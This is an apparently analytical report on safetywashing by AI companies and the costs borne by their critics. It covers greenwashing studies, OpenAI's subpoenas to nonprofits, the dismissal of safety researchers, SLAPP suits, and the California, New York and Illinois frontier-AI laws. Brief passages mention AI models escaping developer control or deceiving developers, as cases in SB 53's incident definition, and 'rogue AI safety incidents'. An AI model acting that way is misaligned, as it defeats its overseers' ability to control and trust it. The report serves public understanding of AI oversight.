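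This argument depends on critics, because their demands turn the talk into action. It is an argument only against treating every unfinished goal as a lie, because a company that expects to be called a fraud for trying and falling short will announce only what it has already done.

Companies can also talk instead of acting. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study of American electric utilities that joined a voluntary programme for reporting cuts in greenhouse gases. Between 1995 and 2003 the participants reported reductions, but their actual emissions rose, while utilities that had stayed out cut theirs. The programme let companies report their successful projects without giving their total emissions. Utilities that expected to grow may have been more eager to join, so the programme didn't necessarily cause the increase. But several years of reporting reductions evidently didn't lead participants to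 cut enough to stop their emissions from rising.

The Net Zero Banking Alliance, a group of banks that promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions, drew much more public attention and had nearly 150 members at its peak. In 2025, after several of its biggest members had left, it abandoned its pledge to limit warming to 1.5°C and then voted to disband. The banks had made their promises as a group, and they found it easier to leave when others were leaving too. Trellis points out that when one company retreats, its rivals face less pressure.

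OpenAI's decision to slow work on Astra is a better case for aspirational talk, because the company had committed in advance to act at a set threshold. The utilities, by contrast, chose their own measure of success, and the banks could leave. A promise seems more likely to affect conduct when it specifies an action, outsiders can tell when the action is due, and withdrawing the promise would embarrass the firm. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which shows that even a prominent commitment may not last.

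Christensen and colleagues recognise several of these problems. Vague goals let managers deny that they promised anything specific. Repeated announcements can also lead to "aspirational inflation", in which audiences hear so many ambitious claims that they stop expecting any of them to matter. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that employees pay attention to a company's ideals at first but disengage if managers keep repeating rhetoric that its practices contradict. Much of this is theory, supported by interviews and case studies. A stronger test would compare companies that made ambitious promises with similar companies that didn't.

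### When distrust spreads to honest work

An accusation that applies to almost every company gives honest ones no advantage. When TerraChoice repeated its survey of green claims in 2009, it found fault with 98% of the 2,219 products it checked. A manufacturer that had corrected its worst exaggerations since the first survey would probably still have failed.

Distrust of companies can also spread to the subject they talk about. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) accepts that technology companies use the language of ethics to avoid regulation. But she argues that, in condemning this, critics have come to treat ethics itself as trivial, which she calls ethics bashing. In her view, they mistake ethics for a communications strategy to cover up bad behaviour, a substitute for political organising, or detached academic theorising about problems that need practical answers.

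Bietti sees moral philosophy as a method of inquiry that people can use to judge an ethics board, a law or a protest movement. This seems right, because someone who calls an ethics board a sham must already have some idea of what a proper one would do. Critics can still attack a board just as harshly, for example for having no power to stop a product, without concluding that ethics itself is public relations. We can't tell from Bietti's argument how common ethics bashing is, and the AI companies that promote ethics boards would benefit from exaggerating it.

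Harcourt (2026), a philosopher and the interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, has a different objection to relying on this kind of criticism. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, he argues that people can use criticism of AI to obscure their own responsibility for the values and behaviour that AI systems embody.

The forum discussion about Epoch shows how distrust can spread through a field. The critic began with the records of a few companies, then doubted the sincerity of AI safety researchers in general. A researcher at Google DeepMind replied that many colleagues cared deeply about reducing existential risks and that it would be "completely shocking" to learn that half of them did not. The researcher had much more direct knowledge of those colleagues but had a personal stake in the answer. Neither had data, so a newcomer would have struggled to tell who was right.

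### How people react to the truth

In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) tested how people respond when they learn that a company has misstated its use of AI. They asked 401 American adults to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company that claimed either to use AI or not to use it, then falling ill a few months later and being paid less than they had expected. Participants then learned whether the insurer had in fact used AI to calculate their coverage, and rated the insurer on seven-point scales. Each combination of claim and actual use had about 100 participants.

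| What the insurer said and did | Attitude to insurer | Likelihood of renewing | Sense of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it used AI, and did | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Said it used AI, but didn't | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Said it didn't use AI, but did | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| Said it didn't use AI, and didn't | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared each false claim with the same claim made truthfully. Falsely denying the use of AI lowered attitudes by 1.27 points, a large effect, while falsely boasting about it lowered them by 0.05, which could easily be chance. They concluded that people feel betrayed when a company hides its use of AI but have come to expect exaggeration.

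The insurers in that comparison differed in whether they used AI as well as in whether they told the truth. People may have disliked the false denial partly because they disliked having AI calculate their coverage. Comparing insurers that behaved the same way gives the opposite result. Among those that didn't use AI, the one that falsely claimed to use it scored 0.95 points lower than the honest one. Among those that did, the one that falsely denied it scored 0.37 points lower. So the experiment doesn't show that people forgive boasting.

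It does show how an audience can make lying pay. Suppose that people who never discover a false denial rate the insurer at 3.39, as they would an honest one. An insurer that uses AI gets 2.49 if it admits this and 2.12 if it denies it and people find out. On average, denying it is better unless the chance of discovery is above

(3.39 − 2.49) / (3.39 − 2.12) = 0.71

Few critics could expose seven in ten such denials. That figure is a rough calculation from one imaginary insurer in an unpopular industry, and the participants learned the truth for certain, without having to weigh a critic's claim against the company's reply. Still, if people punish a company almost as much for admitting something as for lying about it, exposing the occasional liar won't make other companies honest.

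### What critics can do

Companies are most likely to go quiet when they already have a good reputation, can choose whether to report, and know that outsiders can't tell what they have measured. Critics can make silence less attractive by asking every large company in an industry the same question and publicly naming those that don't answer. The AI Safety Index does something similar by giving low grades to companies that publish little. This method can reward paperwork, but it at least stops a company from doing better than its rivals by saying less.

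Critics penalise candour most when they take all their evidence from a company's own documents and don't compare it with other companies. To reduce this penalty, they can say where the evidence came from and grade disclosure separately from conduct, so that a company gets credit for publishing a bad result even as they criticise the result. A polite sentence acknowledging the disclosure may not be enough to encourage it. In the payoff example, the well-regarded company would prefer reporting both results to silence only if it gained at least 6.4 extra points for doing so, or if outsiders cut the credit they give it for an unreported project from 8.2 points to below 3.

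Praising a firm can also make things worse. *Avoiding the Appearance of Virtue* (Lewis and Carlos, 2022) examines why some organisations perform worse after receiving a positive rating. Praising a specific disclosure is safer than describing the company as responsible.

Companies are most likely to abandon ambitious promises when the goals are hard and critics treat a missed target like a lie. Critics can ask for interim targets and say in advance what progress they would accept. They can then accuse only companies that hide a missed target of deception. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* similarly urges NGOs to encourage openness without "punitive overreaction".

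Distrust spreads most easily when an accusation covers a whole industry and gives no example of anyone doing better. NewClimate avoided this by describing what replaced Danone's old claim, which gave other companies something to copy. Critics should also separate a firm's conduct from any lie about it, since an insurer that admits to using AI deserves a different accusation from one that denies it.

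Milder criticism won't do much to get companies to speak up if they are silent for other reasons. The company that hid its electric vehicles from a reporter did so because it was afraid of the White House, and campaigners could not have eased that fear.

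## What does it cost the critics?

A campaign group that accuses a company of ethical washing will probably never have to defend itself in court, but it may still have to pay lawyers, and it can lose insurance, funding or access to the company's products. Its staff may spend months under strain. An employee who speaks up about their own company can lose their job. In AI, those affected have been very small organisations and people who depend on the companies they might criticise.

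### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. As part of its defence, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, among them. Subpoenas also went to Encode, which had three staff, and the Midas Project, whose only staff member was its founder, Tyler Johnston. He said the organisation had brought in less than $75,000 the year before.

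Encode's case began in early August, when OpenAI subpoenaed both the organisation and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, 2025). A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home at dinner time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces the nine requests. Six were mainly about Musk, including whether he had helped found Encode, funded it or tried to buy OpenAI. In the other three, which were much broader, OpenAI asked for the name of every donor with the date and size of each gift, all documents about OpenAI's own governance, and all documents about SB 53, the California AI safety law. Encode had worked on that law, and the legislature was still debating it.

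The subpoena to The Midas Project did not mention SB 53, but it covered all the group's funding sources and everything about OpenAI's governance. Johnston said that complying would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Some of those people had talked in confidence for *The OpenAI Files*, a long report on the company's history, so the demand threatened the group's confidential sources as well as its budget.

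Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. An OpenAI lawyer had earlier described the aim of the subpoenas as exposing conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Kwon called the subpoenas routine and said, of the request about SB 53, that lawyers usually start with broad wording and narrow it by negotiation.

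It was reasonable for OpenAI to want to know whether Musk was funding campaigns against it, since he was suing the company and had offered $97.4 billion for it. Readers of those campaigns would have wanted to know too. But OpenAI could have asked only about Musk. Calvin and Johnston both say they would have told the company that he wasn't funding them. Kwon offered no evidence of such funding in his posts. He had also suggested that the Midas Project appeared suddenly around the time of Musk's lawsuit. Futurism quotes Johnston's reply that the group was 19 months old and had said Musk's management of xAI made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

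We can't tell from this whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Its lawyers may have used the same broad requests they would have sent to a corporation, without thinking much about who would receive them. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the approach might suit a fight between two huge companies but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits.

The matter ended without a ruling on whether the critics had to comply in full. In August a judge who had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering because of how much the company was trying to obtain. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked, at least temporarily, further requests about the bid and any role played by Meta. Encode sent OpenAI an objection refusing to hand over private communications,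 and Calvin says the company never replied. In October Kwon wrote that discovery had closed and the matter was over, with most of OpenAI's questions still unanswered.

OpenAI completed its restructuring the same month. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to DW. The verdict had nothing to do with who funded Encode. Musk promised to appeal, PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported.

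### What the subpoenas cost

Even a subpoena that the recipient mostly refuses to answer costs money, because somebody has to read it and then search the records or draft an objection. Grimmelmann said that asking a court to cancel a subpoena can cost as much as complying, and suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

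The Midas Project had a more lasting problem. When Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. This is Johnston's account, and insurers might have hesitated over a one-person watchdog anyway. If he is right, a demand that OpenAI never enforced left his group without legal insurance if another company objects to its work.

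The subpoenas also diverted attention. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that they had become the focus, when the foundation wanted people to discuss what would happen to OpenAI's charitable assets. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. He kept quiet about the worst of it until the governor had signed SB 53, because he didn't want to distract from the bill.

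But the subpoenas did not silence these two groups. In 2026 Calvin and Johnston were among the most prominent people accusing OpenAI of ignoring its own safety framework. The publicity also hurt OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected, saying the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

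However, Calvin and Johnston are the recipients that a search for effects is most likely to find, because they kept speaking out. A group that quietly dropped its criticism of OpenAI would have had no reason to announce it. Johnston thought the tactic might have worked on him if he had been "a bit more green, or a bit more easily intimidated".

### Three dismissals

Achiam began his objection with "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career". Employees know more than outside critics do, but they also have more to lose. They can be dismissed, and under OpenAI's old exit agreements, former staff who criticised the company could lose their equity.

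In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported the allegation that they had shared material with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), but it did not say what information was involved.

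The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI attributed his firing to the way he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter the three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, also reports both the workers' claim that they were punished for speaking out and the company's denial.

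Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to be able to protect its secrets, and someone authorised to talk to an evaluator can still disclose something they shouldn't. But a company can also easily use a confidentiality rule against someone whose views have become inconvenient. Outsiders can't decide between these explanations without knowing what the researchers shared. The researchers published their letter after they had lost their jobs, so this isn't a simple case of a company punishing people for calling it out.

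Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of an earlier, similar case. Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity and shared it with the board after a serious incident. OpenAI later fired him for leaking. He denied that the material was confidential and said the company had told him he would not have been fired if he hadn't shared the memo. In both cases, the employer talks about information and the employee talks about safety. This might show that OpenAI uses confidentiality as a pretext, or people who worry a great deal about safety may be more willing to share things their employer wants to keep private.

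The effect on the remaining staff depends more on which account they believe than on which is true. The three researchers feared that what OpenAI had said about their dismissal, inside and outside the company, had already discouraged open disagreement. A vague explanation probably makes this worse. An employee who knows which document a colleague leaked can avoid doing the same, but one who hears only of a "breach of trust" may decide to say less to everyone, including evaluators invited by the company.

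### Depending on the company you criticise

A safety researcher who wants to work on the most capable AI models has few possible employers. Criticising one of them could make the others reluctant to hire the researcher, if their managers worry about being criticised too. This applies to students and independent researchers who hope to be hired, as well as to current staff. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI by name in 2025, but xAI was a rival, and criticising their own employers would have been riskier.

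Some employees leave so they can speak out. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on policy, said limits on what he could publish were one reason he left, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In 2024, current and former staff of several AI companies signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public, which was reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. People who leave can speak more freely, but their criticism gradually goes out of date because they no longer see what the company is doing.

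Organisations face a similar difficulty over money. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, is worth about $130 billion, which makes it a possible donor to almost anyone working on AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company and does not have to give away a minimum amount each year. The leaders of other nonprofits were uneasy about this and about the subpoenas. A small charity may therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the foundation even if it never receives a grant.

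Evaluators also need access from the companies. An outsider can examine an unreleased model, or a company's internal records, only if the company agrees, and the company can choose a different evaluator next time. An evaluator that expects to come back might soften a sentence or leave out a finding, perhaps without noticing. Evaluators that are given access don't always stay silent, though. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face breach in late August, after OpenAI had let it investigate. An evaluator that gave up access to keep its independence would often have nothing to report.

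All this probably makes people reluctant to criticize, but nobody has measured the effect. People who join an AI company probably think better of it than people who don't, so some may stay silent because they disagree with the criticism. Those who mix praise with criticism can be sincere about both. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who no longer depends on the company, praised its work on monitoring models while condemning "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Calvin also said, in his post about the subpoena, that some of OpenAI's safety research deserved real praise.

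### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit meant to burden or silence a critic. A company can achieve this without winning the case. If it can afford years of litigation and the critic can't, the critic may apologise, settle or close down long before any verdict, which may discourage other critics.

Greenpeace says that Energy Transfer, the developer of the Dakota Access oil pipeline, has done this to it. The case concerned protests against the pipeline in North Dakota in 2016 and 2017, not accusations of greenwashing or any other ethical washing. It is therefore weak evidence of how often companies sue over such accusations, but it does show how much a critic can owe after losing.

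Energy Transfer sued Greenpeace in federal court in 2017 under a law designed to fight organised crime. A judge dismissed the case in 2019, finding that the evidence fell "far short" of what that law required, but did not rule on the claims under state law. The company then took those claims to a North Dakota state court. After a trial of more than three weeks, a jury found in March 2025 that Greenpeace had incited illegal acts against the company and published false statements that damaged its reputation. The jury awarded the company about $667 million from three Greenpeace organisations.

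Judge James Gion later cut this to $345 million and entered judgment for that amount in February 2026. Greenpeace said the total still included tens of millions of dollars for signing a letter that 500 other organisations had signed. It asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that many local jurors had bad memories of the protests or depended on the energy industry. Gion refused on 2 November. According to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026), he pointed out that every juror had promised under oath to be impartial, and he left the alleged legal errors to a higher court. Greenpeace (2026) announced the same day that it would appeal to the state's Supreme Court.

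Energy Transfer replies that a unanimous jury found Greenpeace responsible after a full trial. This is a good answer to the charge that the suit was baseless, if the verdict survives the appeal, but a weaker answer to the charge that it was meant to silence a critic. A company with a valid claim can still hope that suing will frighten people.

### How often do companies sue over washing claims?

Brendel and colleagues looked for defamation suits and refuted accusations among the 1,211 allegations of misleading claims in their study. They found one, a suit that the Canadian timber company Resolute Forest Products brought against Greenpeace over its campaign against the company's logging. The courts dismissed most of the case.

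One in 1,211 is less than 0.1%, which suggests that naming a company rarely leads to court. But this figure rests on a single case, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. The count also leaves out threatening letters, subpoenas and private settlements, and it covers only published accusations. If campaigners drop the claims their lawyers worry about, the published ones will look safe partly because the risky ones were never published.

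The average also hides who bears the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that defending a suit costs $1 million and that the chance of one is 1 in 1,211 each time a group accuses a company. The expected cost is then

$1,000,000 / 1,211 ≈ $826 per accusation

Greenpeace could treat that as a normal expense. For a group with an income of $75,000, one suit would use up more than 13 years' money, so it would have to close. The danger grows with the number of accusations. A watchdog that publishes 20 a year for ten years has a chance of meeting at least one suit of

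1 − (1 − 1/1,211)²⁰⁰ ≈ 15%

A director might reasonably accept a loss of $826 but not a 15% chance of losing the whole organisation, even though the two figures describe the same risk. This fear will put off small groups first, and some of the most persistent AI watchdogs are very small.

### Protecting the people who speak up

Anti-SLAPP laws are meant to end abusive suits before they become expensive. In most US states that have one, the critic can ask for an early ruling, and the company must show that its claim has a realistic chance of succeeding. If it can't, the court dismisses the suit and the company usually pays the critic's legal fees. North Dakota had no such law when Energy Transfer sued there. These laws wouldn't have helped Encode or the Midas Project much either, because OpenAI had not sued them.

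A newer European Union directive also lets targets of abusive cross-border suits seek compensation. Greenpeace International, which is based in the Netherlands, brought the first case to test it, suing Energy Transfer in an Amsterdam court in February 2025. The case was still moving forward in June 2026 (Drugmand, 2026, *Greenpeace’s Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances*). But in August, Gion ordered Greenpeace International to withdraw any argument in the Dutch case that the North Dakota suit lacked a legal foundation, and barred it from seeking money to offset the verdict. Critics sued in one country may therefore get only limited help from another country's laws.

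Careful checking before publication helps in any country. Truth is generally a defence to defamation, and in the United States a public figure must also prove that the critic knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A group is in a much stronger position if it has kept its sources, had a second person check every sentence and printed the company's reply. Joint letters need the same care, given what Greenpeace says it owes for signing one.

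Critics can also share the cost of lawyers. After Johnston talked to other recipients and found a lawyer, he learned that legal professionals thought OpenAI's requests unreasonable and that he didn't have to hand over everything. If several watchdogs jointly kept a law firm on call, the next recipient would get that advice on the first day.

Insurance spreads a rare but ruinous bill across many groups. But a group has to buy it before a dispute starts, as the Midas Project discovered. Funders who want independent watchdogs could include the premium in a new group's first grant. None of these measures would do much for employees who lose their jobs, whose main protection is whistleblower law.

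## How does public criticism compare with law, audits, whistleblowing and investor pressure?

Public criticism is usually the fastest and cheapest way to challenge a misleading ethical claim, but critics can rarely see inside a company or make it respond. Governments, auditors, employees and shareholders can each do something that critics can't, but each has weaknesses. The table gives general judgements, and individual cases vary.

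| | Speed | Access to inside information | Strength of penalty | Protection against error | Cost to whoever starts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Days to weeks | Little, unless somebody leaks | Usually small | Weak; depends on the critic's own checks | Low, with a small risk of a ruinous lawsuit |
| Law | Months to years | Strong; officials can demand documents and testimony | From nothing to billions of dollars | Strong once a case reaches court | Low for a complaint, high for a lawsuit |
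| Audits | Usually once a year | Strong, within the agreed scope | None directly | Fairly strong if the auditor is independent | The company pays |
| Whistleblowing | Days, once somebody decides to speak | Very strong, but limited to what one person has seen | None directly | Mixed | Possibly a career |
| Investor pressure | Months | Some, through private meetings | Lost votes, a lower share price or new managers | Mixed | Low for a large investor |

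Public criticism can get results much faster than legal investigations or audits. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause six days after a news article about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and was still collecting evidence in October. An annual audit can come many months after the claim it checks, when customers have already relied on that claim.

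Legal action also seems to worry investors more than public criticism does. On average, shares fell more than four times as far after news of environmental charges as after the campaign allegations that Brendel and colleagues studied. The charges concerned more serious misconduct, though, so the legal process doesn't explain the whole difference.

Courts protect companies best against false accusations, because the company sees the evidence, can answer it and can appeal. An investigation offers less protection, because news of it can hurt the company before anybody has proved anything. A whistleblower may know exactly what happened in one team but misunderstand what another team did about it. Public critics have only the safeguards they choose to adopt, such as asking the company for a reply.

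### What California requires of AI companies

In the United States, AI safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, made them a legal duty for the largest developers. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

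These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside testers and manages the risk from models that only its own staff use. If a company changes its framework significantly, it must publish the new version within 30 days and explain why. By the time a company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

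Some information goes only to the state. Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The definition is narrow. If a model escapes its developer's control and nobody is killed or hurt, the escape may count only if the model deceived its developer in a way that greatly increased the risk. The Hugging Face breach might therefore not have qualified.

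SB 53 also bans two kinds of safetywashing. A developer may not say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risk that its frontier models pose or about how it handles that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

The exception covers statements but not conduct. If a court accepted the critics' reading of OpenAI's framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, it might excuse the company for saying it had complied, but the law has no good-faith defence for failing to comply.

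### Where the California law is weak

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to it. If following its own framework would delay a product that earns $1 million a day, the company would lose as much from each day of delay as from the largest fine for one violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception before they passed the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An official finding that a company had lied about safety could still do far more damage than the fine, because customers and investors would hear about it.

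The law also covers only some safety claims. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The law would not cover a false claim that a chatbot is safe for children, or a false claim about a model trained with less computing power, however capable. Starting by January 2027, state officials must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

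Smaller developers of frontier models may not mislead people about catastrophic risk either, but the section on penalties applies only to large ones.

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law but not sue it. Members of the public can report incidents to the state, which may review the reports but doesn't have to. Companies' own incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's annual summary will leave out the companies' names. Critics therefore gain very little from those reports, though they gain a lot from the documents that SB 53 makes companies publish.

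### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The January 2026 bill that rewrote it, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bans misleading statements in almost the same words as California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same ban and adds audits.

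| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must follow a published framework from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
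| Largest penalty for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. This power could matter more than the difference in fines, because officials could respond to a new kind of misleading claim without waiting for legislators. None of the three laws lets private citizens sue over violations of its safety rules.

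### The federal investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

Ordinary consumer protection law is much broader than these state laws. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whatever the size of the model or the risk.

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. It asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and requested marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but declined to say more (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

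The request for marketing materials is the part most relevant to ethical washing. Investigators could compare what a company told its customers with what its own records showed at the time, whereas a critic normally has only the advertisement. But nobody outside the agency knows whether it suspects any particular claim is false, and an investigation is not a finding that either company did anything wrong.

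Politics may also affect which companies the government pursues. According to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026), news of the investigation came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and Curi describes the investigation as one of several steps the administration has taken to show that it is being firm with AI companies. The companies' safety incidents gave the government good reason to investigate, but critics who rely on regulators still need the people in office to share their concern.

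States have their own consumer protection laws. Eight states sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The suits followed an $18 billion settlement in which Meta resolved claims about children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). That is 18,000 times the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53. An old, general law can therefore be a much greater threat to an AI company than a new one written for AI.

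### Fines for AI washing

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has punished companies for AI washing. In March 2024 it announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia ($225,000) and Global Predictions ($175,000). The SEC found that Delphia had claimed to use clients' personal data in an AI system that picked investments, although it had no such system, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had misled investors about its voice-ordering system for drive-through restaurants, but did not fine it.

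None of these cases concerned safety. They were also easier to prove than most accusations of safetywashing, since investigators could find out from the company's records whether the system existed. They can't determine as clearly from records whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

These cases apply a more general rule that a company may not mislead investors about something that matters to their decision. Safety could matter a great deal to people buying shares in an AI developer, so a developer that sells shares to the public has another reason to be careful about its safety claims. Anthropic was pitching its planned share offering to investors on 26 October, the day the FTC demanded testimony from its executives (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

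### Europe's greenwashing rules

The European Union has gone further on environmental claims, though it has not adopted its most ambitious plan. The proposed Green Claims Directive would have required companies to support claims such as "carbon neutral" with evidence and have them independently verified. It also included rules for environmental labels and penalties for companies that broke them. In June 2025, after more than two years of negotiations, the European Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal because of the administrative burden.

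The EU kept a separate directive, adopted in 2024, whose rules were due to apply from 27 September 2026. They ban vague claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can show outstanding environmental performance. They also ban labels that have neither a certification scheme nor a public authority behind them. A company cannot call a product climate neutral on the grounds that it has paid for emission cuts elsewhere. Promises about future performance need a detailed public plan that an independent expert regularly checks. Unlike the abandoned proposal, these rules do not generally require companies to have claims verified before using them, so critics still have plenty of claims to check.

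Dutordoir, Struyfs and van Brenk (2026), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Legitimacy*, measured how the share prices of EU-listed companies moved on six dates between March 2023 and June 2024 when news made the Green Claims Directive more likely to become law. On average, prices showed no clear reaction. Investors apparently expected either that the directive would cost the typical company little or that its costs and benefits would be about equal.

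More surprisingly, among 1,524 of these companies, shares in those with a record of greenwashing did better than others on the six dates. So did shares in companies from countries with weaker regulation and in industries that depend on government contracts. Dutordoir and colleagues argue that a strict law would have made these companies' claims more believable. A customer has little reason to trust a green label from a company that has misused one before, but might trust it if an independent body had checked it.

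Investors may instead have thought that the law would end a scandal at little cost, or that it would be too weak to hurt anyone. When the Commission announced the withdrawal, share prices again showed no clear average reaction, and the companies that had gained most did not lose those gains. Dutordoir and colleagues conclude that the gain in credibility lasted. But a law that never took effect can't have verified anybody's claims, so investors may have priced in very little to begin with. The study shows that investors did not treat a ban on greenwashing as a disaster for business, but it did not measure whether companies became more honest.

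### What an auditor can see

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law. The audit includes checking whether the developer followed its own framework and whether it made misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to look for some forms of safetywashing.

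A public critic sees the documents a company publishes, after the company has removed trade secrets and security details. The Illinois auditor sees the full versions and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could find out when staff began using the model, which safeguards were running then and who decided they were enough. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority, which an outsider can't tell from an organisation chart.

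The public learns much less than the auditor. The company may restrict note-taking and copying, make the auditor read documents on its premises and require confidentiality. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of it, and the copy it sends to the state is redacted too. The audit tests compliance with the law and the company's own framework, so a company with a very lenient framework could pass every year.

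The greater danger is that auditors will be lenient with the companies that pay them. The Illinois law bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. But the company still chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year. Few AI developers have revenue above $500 million, so losing one client could seriously hurt a specialist auditor. Even an auditor that isn't corrupt might accept a doubtful explanation that a less dependent one would have questioned.

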